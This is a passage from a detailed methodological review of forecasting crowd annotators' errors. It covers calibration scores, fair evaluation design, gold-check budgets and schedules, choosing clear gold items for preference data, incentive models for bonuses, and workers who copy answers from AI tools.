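A forecast can also give a probability for each judgment. In the example, 24% of the flagged judgments are wrong, as are 2.3% of the others (20 of 875). A forecast that gives those two probabilities is calibrated, because errors occur at the predicted rates. Calibration matters when a developer uses the probability in a calculation, for example to decide whether a recheck is worth its cost. But a forecast of 5% for every judgment is also calibrated, and it doesn't help a reviewer choose which judgments to check.

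Two scores measure calibration and the ability to tell judgments apart at the same time. Let p be the forecast probability that a judgment is right, y the outcome (1 or 0), and q the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Then

log loss = average of −ln(q)

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Lower is better for both.

| Forecast probability of an error | Log loss | Brier score |
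|---|---|---|
| 5% for every judgment | 0.199 | 0.0475 |
| 24% for the 125 flagged, 2.3% for the rest | 0.164 | 0.0423 |
| 60% for the 125 flagged, 2.3% for the rest | 0.198 | 0.0585 |

The last two forecasts flag the same judgments, so their precision and recall are identical. The exaggerated probabilities remove nearly all the improvement in log loss and make the Brier score worse than that of a forecast that gives every judgment the same probability.

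Log loss and the Brier score are both useful for choosing between models, because a forecaster gets the best expected result under either by stating the probability they believe. Log loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily. If a forecast gives an error a probability of 0.1% and the error happens, that judgment adds 6.9 to the total log loss but only about 1 to the Brier total. Log loss therefore suits decisions that depend on very small probabilities, such as letting a trusted worker's judgments through without review. The Brier score is safer when a few incorrectly marked judgments could otherwise decide the comparison.

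### Setting up a fair test

Each forecast should use only information available when it would have been made. Splitting judgments at random into training and test sets breaks this rule, because a model could be trained on Bob's eighth answer before forecasting his seventh. Features can also contain information about the future. If a researcher divides the number of judgments so far by the worker's final total, the result reveals when the worker is about to quit. If experts mark the checks overnight, forecasts for the afternoon shouldn't use the results of that morning's checks.

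A forecast should first beat the worker's running accuracy, calculated with at least one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. A second baseline should pool all workers but account for each item's difficulty. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 judgments are on easy items, which everyone gets right 98% of the time, and 100 are on hard items, which everyone gets right 68% of the time. The worker's overall accuracy is still 95%. Flagging every hard item catches 32 of the 50 errors with only 100 flags, which is better than the forecast in the example and requires no information about the worker. This baseline has a log loss of 0.151 and a Brier score of 0.039.

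A per-worker model that beats running accuracy may therefore have learned only to recognize hard items. The pooled baseline can account for this by estimating difficulty from other workers' earlier answers to the same item, or from answers to similar items if nobody has answered it yet.

Studies should also report results for each worker. In the 2014 data, three of the 63 workers supplied more than a sixth of the judgments, so an average over all judgments would depend heavily on them. But individual results are noisy. Even with 50 errors, a measured recall of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%, and a careful worker with 100 judgments will have made only about five errors. A researcher can calculate the difference between two models for each worker, average the differences, and resample whole workers to see how much the average depends on who took part.

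The last control concerns the order of the items. Suppose some batches are harder than others, so that every worker gets 90% right in half of the batches and 40% right in the other half. Each worker's chance of being right is constant within a batch, but errors still cluster in the record, with a correlation of about 0.27 between neighbouring answers in the same batch. In the time-series model, this would look like a worker whose good and bad spells tend to last.

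Holding out whole topics or batches can expose the mistake. The researcher freezes the worker's record when a new batch begins and forecasts every judgment in the batch without using any of its results. Training the model on other batches isn't enough if its forecasts can still use the first few errors in the new batch to predict more. However, freezing the record also hides a real, temporary drop in the worker's accuracy if it falls within one batch. Giving every worker the items in a different random order avoids this problem.

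Random order doesn't remove differences between working days, though. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying. Among items from one group of recent papers, one annotator marked 5.6% as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, but a model fitted to the whole sequence might find a rising trend and wrongly expect it to continue. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, so the findings might have affected the later answers.

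### Which controls the 2014 and 2015 tests had

| Control | Time-series model (2014) | Thirteen-feature model (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts forward in time | Yes, after 10 judgments | Yes, after 20 judgments |
| Comparison with running accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Pooled model with item difficulty | No | No |
| Results per worker | Yes | Yes |
| Whole topics or batches held out | No | No |
| Log loss or Brier score | Log loss | Neither |

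Jung and Lease were forecasting whether the worker would be right, so the balance that matters for their use of accuracy is between right and wrong judgments. They defend it instead by noting that relevant and non-relevant pages were about equally common. Accuracy was still a tolerable measure because the TREC workers made so many errors.

Their other measure, mean absolute error, rewards overconfidence. For a worker who is right 95% of the time, a forecast of 95% has an expected error of 0.095, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.05. The feature model scored 0.340 and running accuracy 0.458. Rounding every running-accuracy forecast to 0 or 100% would have improved its score to 0.401 without adding any information. The feature model's lead in accuracy still stands, but its mean absolute error doesn't show whether its probabilities were any good.

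The feature model beat running accuracy for nearly every worker, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a confound that affected every worker, such as runs of similar pages like those about jaguars, could produce the same result. Jung and Lease could test for this by scoring the first judgment after each topic change separately. If the model's lead mostly disappears on those judgments, it was probably learning about the runs.

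They could also have built a rough difficulty baseline from other workers' answers. *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 4.6 answers per item in the TREC collection, so many of the pages had answers from other workers.

A later paper only partly supports the result. Jung and Lease (2015), in *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, used a different learning algorithm and got 80.7% accuracy when the algorithm had a gold label for every judgment. This suggests that the original score wasn't due to the choice of algorithm. But the 49 workers came from the same TREC collection, the same experts marked their judgments, and accuracy was again the only measure. Yin and Chen tested the 2014 model on new tasks and got less favourable results.

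### Stable quality over months

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), a much larger study, suggests that the worker's average may be hard to improve on. It analysed work that Mechanical Turk workers did for Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images. Some workers wrote descriptions of parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked those questions and answers. The study covered everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind.

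| Type of work | Workers with 100 or more tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers changed by only about three percentage points on average, up or down. The workers who checked questions and answers also became about 25% faster without becoming less accurate.

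Hata and colleagues had no gold labels for most of this work, so they relied on majority votes of other workers. Their own review of 1,000 items agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time. New workers who voted on 15,000 items six months later reached the same decision 99.3% of the time. These results are good evidence that majority votes are reliable for judging what a photograph shows, but repeating the vote wouldn't reveal a mistake that most workers share.

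To test whether workers were aiming for the minimum acceptable quality, the researchers hired 1,134 people to check image descriptions. They required either 70% or 96% accuracy on recent gold checks, and let only some workers see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor seeing the score had a significant effect on it. But when the requirement was 96% and workers could see their scores, 200 of 267 stopped after falling below it. When workers leave as their accuracy drops, the long-serving workers who remain can look more stable than the group that originally joined.

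Hata and colleagues took workers who had completed at least 200 question-and-answer tasks and tried to predict each worker's average accuracy over the last 10% of their tasks.

| Forecast | Average error after 5 tasks | Average error after 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's average so far | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| S-shaped learning curve | 3.7 points | 1.4 points |

Using the average of all workers as the prediction for each worker missed by 6.9 points. This baseline seems strangely weak, because workers with at least 100 tasks had a standard deviation of only 6.0 points at the end, and guessing that group's average would miss by no more than 6.0 points on average. If both figures are right, workers with 200 tasks must have varied more.

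Five tasks also contain far more information than five judgments. Each task asked for seven questions and answers on each of two images, so five tasks produced about 70 question-and-answer pairs for others to mark. If a worker's accuracy never changed and each pair was independent, chance variation in those 70 pairs and in the final tasks would produce an average error of about 3.5 points. The observed error was 3.4 points, about what we would expect from workers with stable accuracy.

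The results after 200 tasks are harder to interpret. The learning curve did better than the simple average, which fits the researchers' observation that many workers improved briefly and then levelled off. But for workers who completed fewer than 223 tasks, the first 200 overlap with the last 10%, so some of the judgments being predicted had already been used to make the forecast.

A next-judgment forecast is meant to identify which judgments to recheck. Even a perfect forecast of long-run accuracy can't do this, because knowing that our example worker will be right 95% of the time doesn't show which 50 judgments will be wrong. Hata and colleagues tested whether the quality of a worker's judgments stays stable over time, but didn't try to forecast individual errors.

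*Cascading Biases* (2022) gives some further support for stability. It examined whether people writing questions about text passages took more shortcuts, such as working very quickly, as they went on. The correlations between shortcuts and position in the sequence ranged from −0.09 to 0.02. These correlations would detect a steady trend but could miss short bad spells, and a shortcut isn't necessarily an error.

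In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. Neither working speed nor tweet length explained much of the difference.

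Fatigue may explain this, but the later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether all three became less accurate or their standards drifted apart. The average run of identical labels also grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers took as a sign of "autopilot". Given the shares of positive, negative and neutral tweets in the final dataset, a random order would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A change in the mix of tweets could therefore explain some of the increase.

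### How a stable worker can make predictable errors

A worker's average accuracy can stay the same while individual errors are predictable, as with Alice's alternating answers. A more realistic worker might be focused for 90% of judgments and distracted for 10%, with distracted spells lasting ten judgments on average. If accuracy is 98% when focused and 68% when distracted, the worker is right 95% of the time overall. Out of 1,000 judgments, 50 are expected to be wrong, and 32 of those errors occur during distracted spells. The average over 1,000 judgments would typically vary by only about 1.3 points, so it would look stable from month to month.

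These are the same accuracies as in the example with easy and hard items. If the hard items arrived in groups of about ten, we couldn't tell from the correctness record alone whether the worker was distracted or the items were hard, but we could tell from other people's answers to the same items.

The preceding items can also affect a judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that a run of highly subjective texts made them score the next texts as less subjective. This could create predictable errors without any decline in effort or skill. It is one annotator's impression, but a forecaster could test it by adding the previous few items to the model.

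The worker's answer can also help predict whether it is wrong. *Efficient Online Crowdsourcing with Complex Annotations* (2024) describes workers who are right two thirds of the time whichever label is correct, on a task where label A is five times as common as label B. Their A answers are right with probability 10/11, but their B answers are right with probability only 2/7. A reviewer can use this difference to choose which answers to recheck.

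### What data could settle the question

A good test needs long records in their original order, with the worker, item, batch and time attached to every judgment. Several people should answer each item, in different random orders, so that the researcher can distinguish difficult items from periods when a worker makes more mistakes. The decisive comparison is between a model that uses the worker's average and the item's difficulty and one that also uses the worker's recent results. If recent results don't improve the forecast, the short-run patterns probably aren't habits of the worker.

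The marked judgments also have to be close together. In the example with ten-judgment distracted spells, the correlation between neighbouring answers is about 0.15, which would be twice its standard error after around 170 consecutive judgments. If an expert marks only every twentieth judgment, the correlation between successive marked answers drops to about 0.016, and the same level of evidence takes around 15,000 marked judgments. People running a project with sparse gold checks could easily conclude that a worker is stable because the checks are too far apart to reveal the bad spells.

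The best public data for this test may be NetEaseCrowd, which Wang and colleagues collected from a commercial platform. It contains about 6 million timestamped answers from 2,413 workers, with about six answers per item. Some workers' accuracy on a set of tasks differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, though a gap that large could arise by chance if the worker answered only a few items in the set. For two workers with more than 50,000 answers each, the correlation between accuracy on one set and accuracy on the next few exceeded 0.3.

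That correlation could come from the workers or from the order of the sets. Each set contains one type of task, such as comparing gestures or faces, and workers' accuracy differs between types. Someone who does several difficult sets in a row will have a run of low scores. Researchers could separate these explanations because the dataset identifies the type of task and has enough answers per item to estimate difficulty. However, the answers it treats as true come partly from combining the workers' own votes, which makes the separation harder.

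No published test seems to forecast a worker's next choice between two chatbot answers and compare that forecast with one based on the worker's running accuracy. One reason is that many open preference datasets don't identify the workers, as Huang and colleagues note. HelpSteer2 doesn't, so they had to treat each position in its list of annotations as one person. That may be enough to find broad differences in how people score answers, but it can't provide one worker's judgments in order.

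*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports per-person inconsistency rates for PRISM and PluriHarms, which shows that both datasets link ratings to individuals. These rates were calculated after the ratings were collected, so they aren't forecasts. A developer could test forecasts without gold labels by repeating some preference pairs and predicting, before each repeat, whether the worker's choice will match the first. The pooled baseline would need to include how close the two answers in each pair are, since almost anyone may reverse a choice between nearly equal answers.

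## Spending a small budget of gold checks

The thirteen-feature model reached 80% accuracy when an expert's answer was available for every judgment. A real project can afford far fewer, perhaps fifteen gold checks for a worker who gives more than a hundred judgments. The developer has to decide when to make those checks and which items to use. If pay depends on the results, the developer also has to consider how workers will respond.

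### Checking at the start or throughout

In their 2015 study of limited supervision, Jung and Lease compared two schedules of gold checks for 49 workers from the TREC collection, who had given an average of 134 judgments each. One schedule put all the checks at the start, so the model got no feedback on whether the worker's later judgments were right. The other put ten checks at the start and spread the rest evenly over the worker's remaining judgments. After the first ten, this meant one check about every 25 judgments with a budget of 15 checks, and one every two or three with a budget of 60.

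| Gold checks per worker | Forecasts correct, all checks at the start | Forecasts correct, later checks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56.1% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| 25 | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| 40 | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| 60 | 75.2% | 75.9% |

When every judgment was checked, the same model was right 80.7% of the time. The number of checks mattered much more than their timing. Spreading the checks out gave a slightly higher score at all ten budgets Jung and Lease tried, but the difference was statistically significant only at 15 and 20 checks, and it was always less than one percentage point from 25 checks on.

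Other choices mattered more than the schedule. With 30 checks at the start, the model in this study scored 66.5%, while the original thirteen-feature regression scored about 70% in Jung and Lease's test on 54 workers.

Early checks are enough if a worker's behaviour is stable, but they go out of date if it changes. Consistent with this, Jung and Lease found that spreading out 30 checks helped most with workers whose time patterns, as measured by φ, varied most. The average gain at 30 checks was only 0.3 points, so forecasts for some of the other workers must have become less accurate.

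A record of 134 judgments leaves little time for a worker's accuracy to drift, so the study may understate the value of later checks on a long job. If a worker is right 90% of the time for a month and 70% of the time after that, checks made only in the first week will never reveal the decline. A developer who checks every twentieth judgment can detect it, but slowly. Collecting the 40 checks needed to tell the two levels apart reliably takes about 800 judgments, and in that time the worker will make about 160 more errors than they would have at 90% accuracy.

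To space the checks evenly, the developer also has to know how many judgments the worker will give. Jung and Lease acknowledge that developers may not know this in a real project. The developer can instead give every judgment the same small chance of being a check, such as 5%. But isolated checks are poor at revealing short bad spells, so a developer who suspects them should save part of the budget for a few blocks of consecutive checks.

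Other workers' answers could fill the gaps between gold checks, but they may arrive too late. Jung and Lease point out that a worker won't wait for colleagues to finish the same item before starting the next one. They suggest updating the worker's model later, once enough answers have come in. This would help forecast the judgments of a worker who stays for weeks, but not of one who leaves after an afternoon.

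### Learning from unchecked judgments

When nobody has checked a judgment, only four of the thirteen features are available: the time spent, the number of judgments so far, whether the topic has changed, and how familiar the worker is with it. The other nine depend on whether the worker was right. The model also has no outcome to train on.

Jung and Lease's solution is to enter each unchecked judgment into the training data twice, once as right and once as wrong. Each copy gets a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 is the weight of a checked judgment. Researchers call these weighted guesses soft labels. If the worker's measured accuracy is p after t checks, and k judgments have passed since the last check, then

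weight as right = L(p, t) / k

weight as wrong = L(1 − p, t) / k.

L is the lower end of the exact confidence interval for that share. Using the lower end gives less weight to guesses based on a short record, and dividing by k reduces the weight further as the last check gets older.

If a worker gets eight of ten checks right, the lower end of the 95% interval is 44.4% for their chance of being right and 2.5% for their chance of being wrong.

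| Judgments since the last check | Weight as right | Weight as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| 24 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

All 24 unchecked judgments together have a weight of about 1.8, so they influence the model less than two gold checks would.

When later checks were spread out, soft labels raised forecast accuracy from 58.6% to 61.8% at 15 checks, and from 75.9% to 79.1% at 60. Jung and Lease describe the gain as up to 5.5%, a relative increase equivalent to 3.2 percentage points. At 15 checks, soft labels add about as much accuracy as six more checks would, with no extra spending.

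Soft labels also removed most of the benefit of spreading checks out. When all the checks came at the start, accuracy with soft labels was 61.3% for 15 checks and 79.8% for 60. With 45 or more checks, checking at the start did slightly better than checking throughout.

A soft label can't contain new information about whether the worker answered that item correctly. Part of the improvement may come from making the model rely more on the worker's average. The worker in the example was right four times as often as wrong, but the weight for "right" is about 18 times the weight for "wrong". Taking the lower end of both intervals, which was meant to be cautious, exaggerates this difference and pushes the model towards always forecasting "right" for this worker.

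The results fit this explanation. With 30 checks, soft labels improved the forecasts for 29 of 45 workers, and they tended to help more when the worker was right more than 60% or less than 40% of the time. For a worker who is right half the time, the two weights are equal and don't push the model in either direction. When Jung and Lease instead took the weights from the model's own previous forecasts, accuracy at 15 checks rose only from 58.6% to 58.7%.

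Dividing the weights by k added 0.7 points at both 15 and 60 checks. Jung and Lease report that this helped most with workers who changed over time, but they measured change by the variance of the correctness record. For a record of ones and zeros, the variance is a(1 − a), where a is the share of right answers. A worker whose accuracy stays at 50% therefore has the highest possible variance without changing, so this result doesn't show that dividing by k corrects for changes in accuracy.

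With 60 early checks, the model scored 79.8%, surprisingly close to its score with every judgment checked, even though it had no information about whether any later judgment was right. Jung and Lease don't say which judgments they scored. If they scored everything after the tenth judgment, they would have used 50 of the checked judgments for both training and testing. For a worker with 134 judgments, a model that had memorized those 50 would need only 66% accuracy on the other 74 to score 79.8% overall. If they scored only judgments made after the early checks, they tested the two schedules on different items, because the periodic schedule can start forecasting at the eleventh judgment. Either way, the small differences between the schedules are weak evidence.

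### What fifteen checks can forecast

These scores should be compared with a constant guess, such as always forecasting "right", but the study doesn't report that baseline for its 49 workers. The closest available figure comes from Jung and Lease's test on 54 workers, where running accuracy scored 59.9%. For the workers in the 2014 study, always forecasting "right" would have scored about 59%.

By that standard, the scores of 56.1% and 58.6% at 15 checks are no better than a guess, and the 61.8% with soft labels is hardly better. The comparison is rough, because the groups of workers differ and the running accuracy was updated after every judgment. But it gives no reason to use 15 checks to predict which individual judgments will be wrong.

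With so few checks, it is hard even to choose between always predicting "right" and always predicting "wrong". Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time, and the forecaster always predicts whichever outcome was more common in the 15 checks. There is a 21% chance that wrong answers will be more common in the checks, so the forecaster's predictions will be correct only 56% of the time on average. Always predicting "right", without any checks, would be correct 60% of the time.

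Careful workers present a different problem, because they make few errors for a model to learn from. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 46% chance of getting all 15 checks right. Even with 60 checks, the expected number of errors is only three, which is too few for a model to learn whether this worker makes more mistakes late in the day, on legal questions or after a change of topic.

Fifteen checks are more useful for estimating a worker's average accuracy, especially when combined with data from other workers, and for finding people who guess. Jung and Lease themselves planned to forecast average accuracy over the next ten or so judgments, which is a more realistic target for a small budget. A reviewer could use that forecast to decide whether someone needs training, but not to choose which of the ten judgments to recheck.

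### Choosing items with clear answers

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that gold checks on preference data should have clear answers and look like the worker's ordinary items.

Gold checks need clear answers because a wrong answer to a close question reveals little about the worker. One example prompt asks for the history of the bed, and both responses are competent short essays that cover much the same ground, so a thoughtful worker could choose either. Another prompt asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One response advises against it and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, while the other explains how to post hurtful comments. If the task is to choose the safer response, nearly every attentive worker should choose the first.

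The checks need to look ordinary because a worker who recognizes them could answer them carefully and guess on everything else. Workers can also identify checks in other ways, and their check results are then weak evidence about the rest of their work.

To find suitable items cheaply, Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model. It scores both responses, and the standard formula converts the difference into a probability p̂ that people prefer the first one. The model's confidence is then

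2 × |p̂ − ½|,

which is 0 for a toss-up and 1 for a certainty. The developer ranks the items by confidence and takes the top few as candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts then remove any bad ones. They recommend using at least a few tens of checks, and up to a hundred.

They tested this idea on six preference datasets. On most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the tenth of items where the model was most confident. Two smaller reward models showed the same trend. But GPT-4, rather than people, supplied the ratings in the UltraFeedback dataset, so the result there shows only that two AI systems agree.

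Agreement of 90% is also too low for a gold label. If one gold label in ten is wrong, a perfect worker will score 90% and look no better than a worker who makes real mistakes. Expert review is therefore an important part of the method, and checking a few dozen candidate items once takes much less work than checking a few dozen judgments from every worker.

### The Prolific experiment

Liu and colleagues tried their checks on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for hiring study participants. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot responses and chose the safer one in each. Seven pairs were ordinary items and two were checks. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both checks right also received a bonus of half that amount. The researchers disclosed in the task description that there was a check and that it looked similar to the other items.

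Half of the workers saw two check items on which a reward model's confidence was extremely high. The other half saw the same two items with a sentence added to the prompt, telling them that this was an attention check and that they should select a particular response. Surveys often use instructions like this to find people who aren't reading.

| Type of check | Accuracy on ordinary items, both checks right | Accuracy on ordinary items, at least one wrong | Difference |
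|---|---|---|---|
| Clear item | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Written instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both types of check separated more accurate workers from less accurate ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that clear items do this better than written instructions, but the evidence is weak. Each worker's accuracy was measured on only seven ordinary items, so luck has a large effect. Even if half of the workers in each group passed and half failed, the 4-point gap between the two differences would have a standard error of about 5 points.

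The checks with written instructions also tested whether workers noticed the instruction, which is slightly different from judging the responses carefully. On the question about the ex, the instruction was to select the response with advice on posting hurtful comments. A worker who compared the two responses carefully but missed the instruction would pick the safer one and fail the check.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the clear items influenced workers' behaviour more. The experiment can't show this, because it compared workers who passed with workers who failed. A careful worker would probably pass and do well on the ordinary items even if the checks didn't affect effort. To measure the effect, the researchers would have to compare the average accuracy of all workers under different checks, preferably including a group with no checks or bonus.

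Two checks also let many guessers through, because a person who guesses on both has a 25% chance of getting the bonus. With ten checks and the same rule, that chance would be about one in a thousand, but a careful worker who gets 98% of clear items right would have an 18% chance of losing the bonus. A longer test should therefore allow an error or two.

### What clear items miss

The ordinary items in the experiment also had fairly clear answers, because Liu and colleagues used only items on which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability of more than 90%. This let them score the workers, but the experiment therefore doesn't show whether passing a clear check predicts accuracy on hard items.

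Gold checks that include only clear items can overstate a worker's accuracy. Suppose a worker is right on 98% of clear items and 68% of hard ones, and 40% of the ordinary work is hard. The worker's real accuracy is 86%, but a developer who uses only clear checks will estimate it at 98%. The estimated error rate is then 2%, when the true rate is 14%.

The two criteria conflict here. Liu and colleagues say that checks should follow the same distribution as the ordinary items, but the items with the highest confidence are unusual by definition. They may look like the rest but be much easier.

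How much this matters depends on how a worker's effort falls short. Liu and colleagues offer two models. In one, the worker guesses on some items and judges the others properly, as in the model behind the expert checks described earlier. In the other, the worker considers every item but is less sensitive to differences in quality. If the responses have scores r(A) and r(B), the chance that the worker prefers A is

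1 / (1 + e^−θ(r(A) − r(B))).

A fully committed worker (θ = 1) follows the standard reward-model formula, while a worker with θ = 0 chooses at random. The table compares workers who fall halfway short in each of the two ways.

| Lead of the better response | Fully committed | Guesses on half the items | Half as sensitive (θ = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| 2.4 points | 92% | 71% | 77% |
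| 9.2 points | 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

Both gold items in the Prolific experiment had a probability above 0.9999, which corresponds to a lead of 9.2 points. Such items quickly expose a guesser, but a worker half as sensitive as a fully committed one still gets 99% of them right at that lead, and would have to answer about 300 to have a 95% chance of making even one error. On items with a lead of 2.4 points, about 60 checks are enough to tell these two workers apart.

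In the sensitivity model, a lead of about 2.4 points is the most informative for detecting a small loss of commitment. That suggests including some items that a careful worker would get right about nine times in ten, not only items that almost nobody could get wrong. Good workers will occasionally miss these harder items, so the developer shouldn't treat a single mistake as proof of carelessness.

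A question with a definite answer can also be hard. If a fluent medical answer gives the wrong dose, a clinician can identify the error, but a hurried worker may miss it. Ranking items by reward-model confidence could miss this item too, because a reward model may score the fluent answer higher. Developers can create such items by inserting an error into a good response. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work that produced gold items in a similar way, by altering existing data, with people choosing the alterations.

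A sensible budget would include both easy and hard checks and record their results separately, because a worker who pays enough attention to pass the easy ones may still get the hard ones wrong. Splitting only 15 checks leaves very few of each kind, so this works best when the developer can pool many workers' results on the same hard items.

### How workers respond to a pass mark

The forecasts so far treat a worker's accuracy as something to measure, but workers can also choose to change it if checks determine their pay. Economists study this situation with a principal-agent model, in which a principal (here the company) pays an agent (here the worker) for effort that the principal can't observe directly.

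Suppose a worker gets a $10 bonus for scoring at least 80% on the checks, and each extra percentage point of accuracy takes effort the worker values at 20 cents. If luck played no part in the score, the worker would aim for exactly 80%. Because bad luck could push the score below 80%, it makes sense to aim a little higher, stopping when another point of accuracy would raise the expected bonus by less than 20 cents.

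The table shows the result for different numbers of checks, under the simplifying assumption that luck affects the score equally at every accuracy.

| Checks | Accuracy the worker chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it if the worker stayed at 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 91% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 400 | 84% | 1.6% | Less than one in a million |

More gold checks reduce the effect of luck on a worker's score, so the worker can aim closer to the pass mark. Workers use much of the added precision to save effort, and so still occasionally fail through bad luck. This makes the test result less informative, because people with different abilities may all settle just above the mark, and those who fail may have worked as carefully as those who pass.

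The company can restore the effort it wants by raising the pass mark. With 400 checks, a mark of about 87% would bring the worker in the example back to 91%. But the worker would again leave only a small margin and still have about a 1.6% chance of missing the bonus.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how quickly this problem shrinks as the number of checks n grows. They measure the company's shortfall, which is the difference between its payoff and what it would get if it could see the worker's effort directly. The shortfall arises because workers dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to pay them more to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck.

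The derivation follows the same steps as the example. A little more effort is worth most near the pass mark, where it is most likely to decide whether the worker gets the bonus. Plotted against effort, this value is roughly a bell curve that gets taller and narrower as n grows. The worker chooses the point past the peak where a little more effort is only just worth making. The distance from the pass mark to that point shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n). At that distance, the chance of missing the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and so does the company's shortfall.

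If workers could choose only between fixed levels of effort, such as careful and careless, the shortfall would fall exponentially with the number of checks. A careful worker would be well above the mark and couldn't reduce effort slightly to get closer to it. The rate is slower because workers can make such small adjustments. Liu and colleagues show that the slower rate also applies when the company grades workers by a more general statistical estimate of their effort, rather than by the share of checks they got right.

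### Paying for every correct check

Linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks answered correctly. For example, the company could pay 25 cents for every percentage point above 60%, with the same maximum of $10. Workers can't earn the full amount just by passing a threshold, so they have a reason to keep improving until another point would take more effort than 25 cents is worth to them.

Linear pay also depends less on luck. In the pass-or-fail example, the bonus has a standard deviation of about $1.90 with 100 checks and $1.25 with 400. For a worker at 91% accuracy under linear pay, the standard deviation is about 70 cents with 100 checks and 36 cents with 400.

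Liu and colleagues find that the company's shortfall under linear pay falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, and that no other pay scheme makes it fall faster. Cutting the shortfall at 100 checks to a tenth would take a total of about 1,000 checks under linear pay, but about 5,400 with a pass mark. These rates apply when n is large. They don't determine which scheme is better with 15 checks, because each rate is multiplied by a constant that depends on the workers and the company.

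The rates also depend on how much each check reveals. If the chance of passing one check is (1 + cη)/2, where η is the worker's commitment as before, the information in each check is

I = c² / (1 − c²η²).

The shortfall is proportional to 1/√(I n log n) for a pass mark and to 1/(I n) for linear pay. At η = 0.9, a check with c = 0.9 contains about 24 times as much information as one with c = 0.3, so under linear pay, one clear check reduces the shortfall as much as about 24 checks on pairs where experts and workers often disagree. Repeated items could also be used to set pay with the same formula, where c depends on how consistent a careful worker is, but a company that rewards consistency also rewards workers who consistently make the same mistake.

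Linear pay has drawbacks too. Liu and colleagues note that it gives the company less control over how hard workers try, whereas a pass mark keeps workers who want the bonus close to a known standard. In the example, a worker who would want 30 cents for the effort of earning each extra point has no financial reason to try harder for 25. To set the rate, the company would need to know roughly how much money its workers would want for extra effort, and this may differ a great deal between an expert and a beginner.

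All these calculations assume that workers respond to pay precisely and deliberately, which they may not. In Hata and colleagues' experiment with accuracy thresholds, people who needed only 70% averaged at least 93%, even when they could see their scores. This suggests that some workers keep to their own standard, but the result may not apply to long preference comparisons, because the task was simple and the threshold determined whether people could continue, not whether they earned a bonus.

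The models also treat poor work as a lack of effort. A worker who doesn't understand tax law can't judge questions about it accurately by trying harder, so a bonus may only penalize that worker. Training or a different assignment would help more.

If bonuses affect the quality of work, as Yin and Chen's models allow, a worker's record from before the company introduced a bonus may predict their later work poorly. The developer should at least record which pay scheme applied to each judgment and make some new checks whenever the scheme changes.

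### Workers who use AI tools

A worker can also paste both responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. The TREC workers couldn't do this in 2011, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether any of their Prolific workers did. Their study's gold checks would probably be poor at detecting it, because the gold items are the ones on which a reward model is most confident, and other AI systems are likely to get most of those right too.

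Suppose a tool is right on 99% of the clearest tenth of items and on 80% of the rest. A worker who copies all its answers will be right 82% of the time, but will score 99% on gold checks chosen from the clearest tenth. Other common checks have similar weaknesses. An attention check that says to select the second response won't catch a chatbot that reads the whole prompt and follows the instruction. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same question, the worker will also pass every self-consistency check, even on items the tool gets wrong.

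Items that experts can answer but common AI tools get wrong would better reveal who is copying from a tool. If each item has two possible answers, a worker who is right 85% of the time on such items will give the tool's wrong answer on about three out of 20, while someone who copies the tool will give it on all 20. The same items may mislead honest workers, so the developer should first try them on people known to work without a chatbot. The checks also need updating, because a new version of a tool may no longer make the same mistakes.

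A worker who uses a tool to look up a date and then compares the responses personally may be more accurate than one who relies on memory. Copying a correct answer is acceptable when the developer wants workers to find factual errors, but when the developer wants their own preferences, a copied answer is wrong even if it matches the gold label.

Copying also makes a worker's correctness record mostly a measure of the tool's accuracy and how often the worker uses it. When the provider updates the tool, the accuracy of everyone who copies from it may change suddenly, and no amount of data on an individual worker would help a forecaster predict that change.

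## Acting on a forecast

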